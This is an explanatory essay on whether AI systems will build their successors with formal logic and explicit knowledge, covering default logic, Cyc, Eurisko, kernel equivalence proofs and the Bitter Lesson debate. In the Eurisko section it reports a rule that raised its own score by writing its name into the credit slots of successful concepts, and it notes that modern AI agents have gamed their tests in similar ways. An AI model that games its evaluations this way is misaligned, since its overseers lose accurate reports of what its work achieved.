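# Will advanced AI systems use formal logic and explicit knowledge to build their successors?

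## What it would mean for AI systems to use formal methods on their successors

Formal methods are ways of writing facts, programs and requirements in a language with exact rules, so that a computer can draw conclusions from them or check a proof about them. In the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI), many researchers expected to build thinking machines largely from material written this way. To build today's leading systems, developers instead train a large network of numbers on data and judge the result by testing it.

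AI systems now help to build other AI systems. A successor, here, is any new or modified AI system that an existing one designs or helps to design. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) lists efforts at NVIDIA, Stanford and several companies in which language models write kernels, the small, fast programs that do the arithmetic of machine learning on graphics processors. According to the paper, none of these efforts comes with a formal guarantee that the kernels are correct. As AI systems take over more of this work, they might write down what a successor should know and prove that it meets its requirements. They might just as well continue to produce trained networks and accept them on the basis of test scores.

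### One fact, written down and learned

Symbolic AI, nicknamed "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, builds systems from symbols and rules that people or programs write down. Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* traces the idea to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who proposed using a formal language to state what a system needs to know and a general-purpose algorithm to work out what to do. Outsiders could then read the system's knowledge and improve its behaviour by adding statements.

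Explicit knowledge representation means storing facts and rules as statements in a language with defined meaning, so that an inference program can use them and a reader can inspect them one by one. *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (Rapaport, 2004) reproduces a version of Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 hypothesis, in which the structures inside the machine must look to an observer like an account of what the machine knows and must also help cause its behaviour. A comment in a program that mentions the colour of tires fails the second condition because the machine skips it.

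Take the fact that tires are usually black. The obvious logical rendering is

$$\forall x\,(\text{tire}(x) \rightarrow \text{black}(x))$$

or "for every x, if x is a tire, then x is black". One red bicycle tire makes it false. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, work through the same trouble with the rule that university professors teach, and their first repair carries over to tires:

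$$\forall x\,((\text{tire}(x) \land \lnot\text{abnormal}(x)) \rightarrow \text{black}(x))$$

Now somebody has to say which tires are abnormal, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Worse, the program cannot apply the rule to a tire until it has established that this particular tire is not an exception. The logician Ray Reiter's answer was the default rule:

$$\frac{\text{tire}(x) : \text{black}(x)}{\text{black}(x)}$$

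A program can follow a rule to conclude that a tire is black if nothing it has accepted contradicts this. A later report that the tire is red cancels the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001) calls such inferences "defeasible", meaning that reasoners draw them tentatively and may retract them.

Defaults can also conflict with each other. If a second default says that wheelchair tires are usually grey, and the knowledge base also holds the fact that nothing is both grey and black, Reiter's logic allows two sets of beliefs about a wheelchair's tire, one in which it is black and one in which it is grey. Someone then has to write a further rule to choose between them. This doesn't rule out the approach, and logic can also express probabilities, as Belle points out, so a knowledge base could attach a number to "usually". But representing that one word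 in one fact takes a fair amount of work.

A neural network picks up the fact during training, without anyone writing it in. Developers start with large blocks of random numbers, called weights, and a program adjusts them in small steps by stochastic gradient descent, as *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* describes. For a language model, each step changes the weights so that the network predicts the next piece of some text slightly better. Developers then train it further on example answers and on scores for its own attempts. Sentences about tires change the weights, as the rest of the training text does. Knowledge stored in the weights and in the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs) is called a learned representation.

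Researchers have a partial account of where such a fact sits. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table: a "key" responds to a pattern in the text, and its "value" favours particular continuations. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) puts the idea in one equation,

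$$Wk = v$$

where $W$ is a block of weights, $k$ is the list of numbers that the network computes on reading the subject ("tires"), and $v$ is a list that encodes the attribute ("black"). To change the fact, an editor looks for an adjustment $\Delta$ such that $(W+\Delta)k$ equals a new value, say the one for "grey". The catch is that the same $W$ also serves other facts, and $\Delta$ has to leave those alone. Deleting a line from a rule base poses no such problem, though the deletion may still affect whatever conclusions rested on that line.

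The equation is also too simple. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activations at some layers with those from a run about a different person, and searched for a set of layers that still produced the right answer but no longer did if any layer was dropped from the set. For most facts the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set also worked. They conclude that the storage of knowledge in these models is "far from being well understood".

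Researchers can still measure a learned "usually" from outside the model. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 common objects take each of eleven colours and turned the ratings into probabilities. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) prints the entry for a carrot, which is 0.797 for orange and 0.023 for brown. Paik and colleagues then had language models score sentences like "Most bananas are yellow", once for each colour. The models' preferences matched the colours that people write about more closely than the colours that people report seeing, and people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". These models were of the GPT-2 generation, so their scores are no guide to current systems. The method does show that the learned fact is a tendency, shaped by the training text, to prefer some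 continuations over others.

### Specifications and proofs

A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows a stated rule, so a program can check it. For example, "t is black" follows in two steps from the second rule above, together with "t is a tire" and "t is not abnormal". Proof assistants such as Lean check derivations with thousands of steps. They check only whether the steps follow the rules, so a valid proof can still give the wrong colour if the premises about tires are false.

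Proving something about a program requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. "Return the same numbers in ascending order" is a good specification for a sorting routine. "Answer questions about tires correctly" is too vague, because it leaves open which questions count, how they can be worded, and who decides what is correct.

### Three separate questions

Whether AI systems will use formal methods on their successors depends on which of these one is asking:

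1. In what form does the successor hold its knowledge? It could hold statements, weights, or a mixture; a system that joins trained networks with symbolic parts is a hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system.
2. With what tools does the existing system design the successor? It might use a theorem prover or an algebra program, or only its own trained judgement and a great many experiments.
3. What is the acceptance rule, the condition that the successor must meet before anyone puts it to use? A proof could serve, and so could a test score.

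The answers can differ for the same system. A language model could use a proof assistant to check the mathematics behind a new training method, train a network with it, and recommend the network because it scores higher than the old one. The model would have used formal methods in the design, but the network's knowledge would be learned and the reason for accepting it would be empirical. A team could also write a large rule base and adopt it because it did well in trials, without any proof. And someone might prove one narrow property of a network whose knowledge remains unreadable.

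### How program code counts

Nearly everything that AI systems contribute to their successors today passes through program code. Code is explicit and symbolic. A reader can go through it line by line, and the computer executes it by exact rules. But a training program is mostly instructions, and an instruction to multiply two matrices is neither true nor false, so the program is not a store of declarative facts like the tire rule. It is not a proof either, because a program that runs may still do the wrong thing. Showing that it does the right thing takes a specification and a separate argument.

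In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count language models that call a code interpreter as one neuro-symbolic approach. In a footnote, they raise but set aside whether plugging in a Python interpreter counts in the same way as plugging in a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The answer matters here because if running Python is enough, every coding assistant already uses symbolic methods on its successors, and the claim that future systems will do so predicts nothing.

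A related mistake is to assume that if an AI system's code is readable, its knowledge will be too. *Glass box learners want to be black box* examines the dream of "writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence and thereby ensuring safety". Suppose someone writes that algorithm. Either the source code contains the fact that tires are usually black, along with countless others like it, and is therefore enormous and hard to follow, or it defines a procedure that learns such facts from data. That procedure may be short and well commented and still produce a block of opaque numbers. A designer could also require the procedure to store what it learns as readable statements, but writing clean training code does not ensure that it will.

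### Replacing one routine

Suppose an AI system is working on a training program and proposes a faster version of one routine, the softmax. This routine turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and language models use it in attention, the step that weighs how much each earlier word matters. The old version computes

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The new version reads the scores one at a time, keeps a running maximum and a running total, and ends up computing

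$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i-M}}{\sum_j e^{x_j-M}}$$

where $M$ is the largest score. This is the form in FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, and Driscoll and colleagues use the pair as their own example.

The usual check is to run both versions on random inputs and compare the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. If the versions agree on 10,000 independently drawn inputs, developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on inputs from the same distribution is below about 3 in 10,000. A training run that calls the routine a billion times could still hit about 300,000 failures at that rate. The estimate doesn't cover inputs from other distributions.

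Testing kernels on random inputs, with a tolerance for small errors, misses some bugs. In *Racer*, Vu and Tan (2026) checked 2,408 kernels from production libraries and report 82 bugs, 41 of which have been confirmed so far. One kernel was supposed to keep only numbers with an absolute value above 0.5, but it also kept those at exactly 0.5, which random sampling almost never produces. Another added a small constant where it should have subtracted it, and the error was smaller than the tolerance that tests must allow for correct fast kernels to pass. By their count, even an ideal tester of this kind could have caught only 47 of the 82 bugs.

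A proof of equivalence covers every valid input at once. For the softmax it is short. The factor $e^{-M}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{x_i-M}}{\sum_j e^{x_j-M}} = \frac{e^{-M}e^{x_i}}{e^{-M}\sum_j e^{x_j}} = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Volta, the checker that Driscoll and colleagues built, automates this. It runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, obtains a formula for each output, and determines whether the formulas are equal. It also checks for data races, errors in which parallel threads read and write the same memory in an unpredictable order. It works only when the input sizes and the number of threads are known in advance, as they often are for kernels of this type.

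The proof concerns exact real numbers, but the machine computes with rounded ones. If both versions are given a score of 100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the old one overflows when computing $e^{100}$ and returns no usable number, while the new one works. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes a more damaging case, in which rounding errors in flash attention were biased in one direction and the training loss, the error that training should reduce, exploded. A change to the softmax that makes no difference in exact arithmetic fixed the problem, and a small GPT-2 model then trained stably for 600,000 steps. An equivalence proof over the real numbers would have held for both the version that failed and the version that worked.

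If the proof succeeds and rounding causes no problems, the developers can expect roughly the model they would have had anyway, and sooner if the speedup holds, but they have no reason yet to expect a better one. They could spend the saved time on more training, but they would have to train the model and measure it to find out whether it had improved. The changes most likely to yield a better model, such as a new learning rule or a different mix of data, alter what the program computes, so requiring equivalence would rule them all out. Proving that such a change is an improvement would require a specification of "better model", and no agreed specification exists for a general-purpose language model. A sensible developer might therefore require a proof for the routine and test scores for the model, whose knowledge would still be stored in its weights.

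### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument about what form an AI system's knowledge should take is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computing power have been the most effective in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in what they know about chess or speech see a gain within the span of a project, but their approach later levels off, and a more general method with far more computation overtakes it.

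His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition, and computer vision. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with self-play did the same in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with computation, and he wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity.

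Sutton's essay makes a historical argument about the first of the three questions, though people sometimes cite it as if it had ruled out logic altogether. He grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. He does not discuss requiring a proof before a system is accepted, and a program that looks for proofs uses search, one of the two methods he favours. Belle and Marcus reject the view that scaling is all AI needs, chiefly because trained networks give no guarantees and can violate constraints that matter for safety. But they are closer to Sutton than this disagreement suggests, because they too list the lack of complete written knowledge in almost every application among the things that held the logical programme back.

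The essay doesn't settle whether its argument applies when no human writes the rules. Sutton's complaint is partly about researchers' time, and an AI system that wrote millions of rules would be using computation to produce explicit knowledge, which looks more like his recommendation than the mistake he describes. His other complaint, that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, applies no matter who writes the rules, because the system would still need a rule for the wheelchair tires and another for the next exception. Cyc, a knowledge base that people built largely by hand, is the longest test of how far writing rules can go.

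## Cyc and Eurisko, two attempts to build intelligence from written knowledge

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to write down common-sense facts, such as that a horse has one head. A few years earlier he had built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules. Cyc is better evidence about how much knowledge people can write by hand, while Eurisko is better evidence about whether a program can then improve what they wrote.

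### What went into Cyc

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc works. The first version stored facts in frames, which are records with named slots, and drew conclusions with if-then rules. Frames could not easily represent some kinds of sentences people often use, such as one about what one government wants another to worry about. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language of higher-order logic. Its statements can be about other statements, functions, or what the inference program is currently doing.

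Staff at Cycorp, the company that later ran the project, decided what to write by reading random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If the word were "roof" instead of "head", "its" would refer to the barn. The staff recorded that horses have heads and barns don't, then looked for the most general version that was still usually true, in this case that animals have heads. Generalising saved a lot of work. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take about 100 million statements. Instead, the team linked Cyc to the Linnaean taxonomy and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls within the other.

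Many statements hold only in some settings. For instance, there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. Cyc's staff file each statement under one or more contexts, also called microtheories, about 10,000 of which have names. Statements in a context share assumptions, such as that the year is 2023, so they don't have to repeat them. CycL can also describe the contexts themselves, for example by stating that the context for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for hockey and for Canadian sports. When a fact P comes from one context and the rule "P implies Q" comes from another, Cyc needs further rules to determine where it may conclude Q.

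### One inference in Cyc

Lenat and Marcus work through a question about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program receives the situation in logical form, with $p$ for the person, $d$ for the daughter and $e$ for the event, along with six rules of thumb. One of them is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big((\text{person}(x) \land \text{parent}(x,y)) \rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

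or "people love their children". The program assumes that $p$ is not smiling and combines statements in pairs until it reaches a contradiction. Told in the forward direction, the argument runs like this:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so $d$ is a child of $p$.
2. People love their children, so $p$ loves $d$.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so $p$ knows that $d$ walked.
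4. There was no earlier event in which $d$ walked, and a first step is a significant accomplishment, so $d$ has accomplished something significant.
5. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so $p$ is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so $p$ is smiling.

The last line contradicts the assumption, so the program returns yes. It can print the steps as its explanation, along with the origin of every rule.

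Each step is logically valid, but the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. They warn that long chains can therefore go wrong, and report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step used a rule that holds 99 percent of the time, and the exceptions were independent, all hundred steps would hold in only about 37 percent of cases.

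Cyc also searches for arguments against an answer and has rules for choosing between the two sides. Suppose most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard from Vitoria, Cyc chooses the argument for Basque because it is more specific. The same rule would determine the colour of the wheelchair tire.

Speed was a bigger problem. A general theorem prover can in principle work on anything written in CycL, but it is extremely slow. The team therefore wrote specialised reasoners, each with its own way of storing the knowledge it needs. One works out all chains of the form "A is in B, B is in C" in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It runs the most efficient one that can make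 progress on a problem, then repeats this until the problem is solved or time runs out. The general prover used to be the last resort. Lenat recalls that his team switched it off around 2013, after more than a million calls to it in a row had timed out, and that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

### Size, cost and results

Lenat and Marcus count tens of millions of assertions in Cyc, almost all of them general rules of thumb. In November 2025, Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* put the number at more than 25 million. The work took about 2,000 person-years over four decades, or roughly ten minutes per assertion at 2,000 hours a year. Lenat and Marcus give no dollar figure, but at an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the labour would have cost about $200 million.

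The most interesting application Lenat and Marcus describe is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had databases of patients' genomes and diseases, which yielded many unreliable correlations between mutations and illnesses. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could then look up in the records. Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that Cyc is slower than the chatbots of 2023 and worse at handling English.

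Outsiders had little chance to check any of this, so most claims about what Cyc can do depend on the word of the people who built it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, writes that Lenat promised him access several times but that he never got it. Wolfram, who created the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha, wanted to try Cyc on word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left after three of her seven fall down a drain. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company "lukewarm" and suggests that this may be partly because Cyc is closed.

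Lenat wrote in 1995 that experience would show how far people could get with something simpler than Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) treats the question as still open. But it also lists machine translation, speech understanding and grammar correction among Cyc's original uses, and credits much of the progress there to neural networks and to knowledge graphs, which are large stores of simple facts about people, places and things. This is fairly unfavourable for Cyc, though it doesn't show that written common sense is useless.

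### Eurisko's rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to create a more general version of any concept that has few examples. By modifying and combining concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, addition, multiplication and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat concluded that his heuristics were written for sets, while AM had moved on to numbers. AM needed new heuristics, so he built Eurisko, which could modify heuristics in the same way as concepts.

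Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes the design. Each rule is a frame, and its content is spread over dozens of slots, among them these:

| Slot | What it holds |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | A quick test of whether the rule might apply |
| IfTrulyRelevant | A slower, more careful test |
| ThenConjecture | The part of the rule that proposes conjectures |
| ThenConjectureFailedRecord | A record of how often that part ended in an error |
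| Generalizations | Broader concepts that include this one |
| Worth | A score from 0 to 1000 |
| MyCreator | The person or rule that created this one |

Eurisko kept lists of tasks, such as finding examples of prime palindromes. It picked the task with the highest rating, gathered the rules attached to the task's concept or to broader ones, and ran those that applied. It then recorded the time spent and the results. Since a rule was stored like any other concept, a rule that modified concepts could also modify rules. Lenat stored the program's main loop in this form too so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

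Scores changed with experience. Energy guns, a weapon in a war game, started with a Worth of 500. That score fell to 100 as simulated ships carrying them kept losing. A separate score for how useful the concept had been to the program itself fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to find analogies with other weapons were unproductive.

### The Traveller tournaments

The war game was Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits. The rules run to more than a hundred pages, and a ship has about 50 parameters. Lenat, who had never played it, added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand, supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, and had the program simulate battles, some 10,000 of them by Johnson's account.

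After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and had them fight. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their scores, and tried a very different design.

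One rule that came out of this was to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships where the limit was 100, and most of them were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left Eurisko with 46 ships and its opponent with 1. Eurisko won the tournament, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a new fleet of fast ships without armour. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time.

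Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko's ships needed 99 people and carried 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat calls such finds loopholes that may have little application to real naval design. He also went through the results about every twelve hours of machine time, removing rules he considered wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win. Eurisko's knowledge was entirely explicit, but the test for keeping it was empirical. A rule stayed, without any proof, if it did well in simulated battles and Lenat didn't throw it out.

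Johnson reports that one new rule's Worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their MyCreator slots, so it received credit for their success. Lenat noticed the rising score and could easily see what the rule did because it was written in readable slots. This readability hadn't stopped the rule from arising or from collecting a high score. AI agents of the 2020s have gamed their tests in comparable ways.

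### Why AM worked and then stalled

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown tried to explain these results. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, put AM's limit down to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The reason, which Lenat also sets out in the Eurisko paper, has to do with how AM stored its knowledge. Each mathematical concept was a short program in the language LISP, and AM made new concepts by changing the code. Consider a program that checks whether two lists are the same. Two empty lists are the same, and an empty list differs from a non-empty one. Otherwise,

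$$\text{same}(A,B) = \big(\text{first}(A)=\text{first}(B)\big) \land \text{same}(\text{rest}(A),\text{rest}(B))$$

Delete the comparison of the first elements, and what remains is

$$\text{same}(A,B) = \text{same}(\text{rest}(A),\text{rest}(B))$$

This is true exactly when the lists have the same length, so a crude deletion has turned equality of lists into equality of numbers. LISP is so close to elementary mathematics that small changes to the code often produce meaningful mathematics.

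Heuristics don't have this relationship with LISP. When Lenat made the same kinds of changes to heuristics written as LISP code, the results were almost always useless or worse. To fix this, he designed the system of slots so that a small change to a rule would usually give another sensible rule. With it, Eurisko considered another thousand mathematical concepts in about 500 hours. Of these, 200 proved interesting, and eleven were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast algorithm whenever a function's inverse will be needed even once, which Eurisko drew from the fact that multiplying is quick and finding all factorisations is slow. But no new heuristic was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

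So the program did well where a person had already found a good notation, and it made less progress as its concepts moved away from those the notation suited. Lenat and Brown wrote in the 1983 version of their paper that finding an appropriate representation was as serious a bottleneck as building tools for people to enter knowledge (reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat*, 2023). Lenat hoped that Eurisko would extend its own vocabulary of slots, and it invented seven useful new ones in mathematics.

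Few people tested the explanation, so it is hard to know how far it holds. Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures.

### What cheap AI labour would change

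At least four things could explain why work on hand-built knowledge stalled, and they have different implications if AI systems write the knowledge instead of people.

Too little labour is the most hopeful explanation, because more writing should help fill the gaps in Cyc's knowledge. Wolfram recalls, however, that the original plan was for a few thousand person-years, and Cyc got roughly that. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work lost coherence and the reporting chains grew. AI systems could relieve much of this problem. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate a great many of Cyc's statements. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and it wrote a formula in which the date touched the object. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the mistake is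 weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Checking may stay laborious for longer than writing. Cyc's staff checked every assertion by hand for truth, generality and context, and they had reason to, since a single step of reasoning can produce tens of billions of new conclusions from the existing assertions.

Cheap labour would only partly fix brittle rules. A knowledge base could have many more exceptions and finer contexts, and would make fewer mistakes, but it would still chain together rules that are only usually true. As an example, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that not all people love their children, and she called turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Attaching probabilities to the rules would help, but as Belle and Marcus observe, the probabilities presumably have to come from data, and combining learned statistics with existing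 logical knowledge is also difficult.

On perception, Lenat and Marcus grant that it may be impossible to express, even in English, what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Describing a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels takes only 256 true-or-false statements. But there are $2^{256}$ such images, about $10^{77}$, and a rule for recognising cats would have to separate those that show a cat from those that don't. People recognise cats without being able to state such a rule, so a faster writer would have nothing to copy down. Belle and Marcus conclude that a purely expert-driven approach is unlikely to succeed on such data unless it hands the work to neural networks.

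The last explanation is that logic was the wrong representation. Wolfram objects that logic describes only certain kinds of things. Cyc could state that Mars is a planet in the solar system, while Wolfram|Alpha had an algorithm for computing its motion. Lenat and Marcus partly agree. They describe the assumption that one representation would be enough as a trap, and Cyc's 1,100 reasoners were the way out. AI systems that only wrote more CycL would fall into the same trap faster. But when Cyc was too slow for some application, its team would ask human experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. AI systems that are good at programming could plausibly do that too. It is uncertain whether they can also invent good notations for subjects where people have none. Eurisko got stuck on that problem, and more ordinary labour doesn't solve it.

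### The case for joining the two

In 2016, Lenat told MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that excelling at Go is very different from holding "prolonged conversations that cause you to make decisions involving human life". Language models now hold such conversations without a hand-written knowledge base. The disagreement has moved on to whether people should trust them, and Lenat and Marcus propose to make them more trustworthy by joining them with a system like Cyc in five ways:

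- Cyc could check a model's output and reject false statements.
- It could generate millions or billions of commonsense statements as training data. People rarely write that everyone believes cats can breathe, so models seldom see it.
- A model could draft new CycL for Cyc to correct, and the corrected versions could train the model to translate better.
- Cyc could work out the consequences of what someone has said in a conversation and pass them to the model.
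- It could supply the reasons for an answer, with the source of each.

Lenat and Marcus report no trial of such a combined system. The closest thing to one is the Cleveland Clinic project, in which statistics supplied the hypotheses and Cyc looked for explanations. Their examples of unreliable models come from 2023 or earlier, but their general point about auditing doesn't depend on those examples, because a trace of Cyc's reasoning shows the rules that actually produced the answer.

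Many researchers share the view that neural networks alone won't be enough. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, the "vast majority" said no. Chaudhri and colleagues cite what is probably the same survey, in which 61.8 percent of participants said human-level reasoning would require at least 50 percent symbolic techniques. It isn't obvious what it means for half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, or whether a language model that runs Python already qualifies. The survey is evidence of what researchers expect, and some prominent ones disagree with the majority. Yann LeCun has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Sutton told *Nature*, where the Scientific American article first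 appeared, that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted" element is probably a mistake.

Chaudhri and colleagues want to try again with an open, shared collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a Python library. Each module would come with its sources and the contexts in which it applies. Modules could be written in several formal languages, including Lean, or in unambiguous English, as long as people can examine and verify the content. This avoids two of Cyc's mistakes, the closed licence and the single notation. The plan, which came out of a 2025 AAAI workshop with more than 50 researchers, is still a proposal, and Chaudhri and colleagues describe the use of language models to write foundational knowledge as under-explored. They also expect the collection to serve as training data for machine learning. A successor trained on it would then hold the written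 knowledge in its weights.

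## AI-written programs in place of trained networks

Cyc's staff wrote its rules by hand, so the work didn't speed up as computers did. AI systems might write rules faster as computing power grows, because a company with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of a programming model. That would remove one of the main reasons hand-written AI lost to trained networks.

### Patel's argument and Sutton's replies

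In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that he read *The Bitter Lesson* as claiming only that careful tuning by researchers scales much worse than computing power, which grows exponentially, and not that such tuning fails. Sutton agreed. Patel then asked him to suppose that developers had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do the work of AI researchers. Their number would grow in line with computing power and soon reach millions. Patel suggested that it might then make sense to have them build good old-fashioned AI and other handmade solutions.

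Sutton objected that Patel was assuming the hard part had been solved, because whoever has AGI has already worked out how to build intelligence, and "then we're done". Patel answered that there are levels above AGI. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which could beat any human at Go but lost every time to its successor, AlphaZero. Sutton replied that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, used no human knowledge and learned only from experience. He asked why, if that worked so well, anyone would bring in another agent's expertise. He also doubted that AI systems that were not yet superhuman could pass on superhuman knowledge.

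This is good evidence about Go, where a computer can simulate the board exactly and play millions of games against itself. A household robot gathers experience far more slowly. The people who wrote AlphaZero played Go much worse than it did, so a designer doesn't need superhuman knowledge to produce a superhuman system. But they wrote a learning method rather than a list of rules for good play. Patel's millions of AI researchers might also do better to design learning methods than to write rules, as Sutton recommends to human researchers.

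Patel asked whether adding complexity by hand would still be a false path with billions or trillions of AI researchers. Sutton replied that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that 70 years of history need not apply to the next 70. He had been firmer earlier in the interview, saying that starting from human knowledge never had to be bad but in practice always had been. He speculated that people get psychologically locked into their approach. Nobody knows whether AI systems lack this weakness or have picked it up from human text, so his speculation doesn't help much with a forecast.

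He also remarked, more usefully, that in mathematics one works out the consequences of assumptions, which he compared to planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". On this view, an AI system could write down the rules of chess and reason from them, but somebody would have to observe how a wet tire grips the road.

### What a billion rules would cost

Suppose an AI system writes a billion rules, uses 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each one, and costs $2 per million tokens. These are round numbers for illustration and not the price of any particular model. The total is

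$$10^9 \text{ rules} \times 1{,}000\ \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{rule}} \times \frac{2\ \text{dollars}}{10^6\ \text{tokens}} = 2 \text{ million dollars}$$

or a fifth of a cent per rule. Cyc's assertions cost about $8 each, on the earlier assumption of $100,000 per person-year. Even if the AI system were a hundred times more expensive, it would produce forty times as many rules as Cyc has for about the same money.

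Checking the rules would cost far more than writing them, because two sensible rules can still give a wrong answer when both apply. A billion rules form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and checking them all at a fifth of a cent per pair would cost about a quadrillion dollars. Most pairs would not need checking, since a rule about tires rarely applies alongside a rule about tax law. But if each rule interacts with only 1,000 others, there are still half a trillion pairs to check, at a cost of about $1 billion, which is 500 times the cost of writing the rules. This estimate leaves out problems that appear only when three or more rules combine.

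This estimate is crude, and an AI system could surely find shortcuts. But it suggests that when rules take little effort to write, much of the difficulty shifts to how they interact. The old problem of handling exceptions also remains, as does the problem of perception, where it isn't clear that there are any rules to write.

### Palm trees, text and Legg's theorem

A 4K colour photograph consists of about 25 million numbers, three for each of its 8.3 million pixels. Critics of hand-written AI ask for a function that counts the palm trees in such a photograph. The function should output a probability for each possible count, since a frond behind a wall may or may not belong to another palm. The critics argue that any such function has to weigh and combine enormous quantities of numbers, so whoever writes it will end up with a large block of arithmetic. On this view, a large team of superintelligent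 programmers could solve the problem, but only by writing something very like a neural network by hand.

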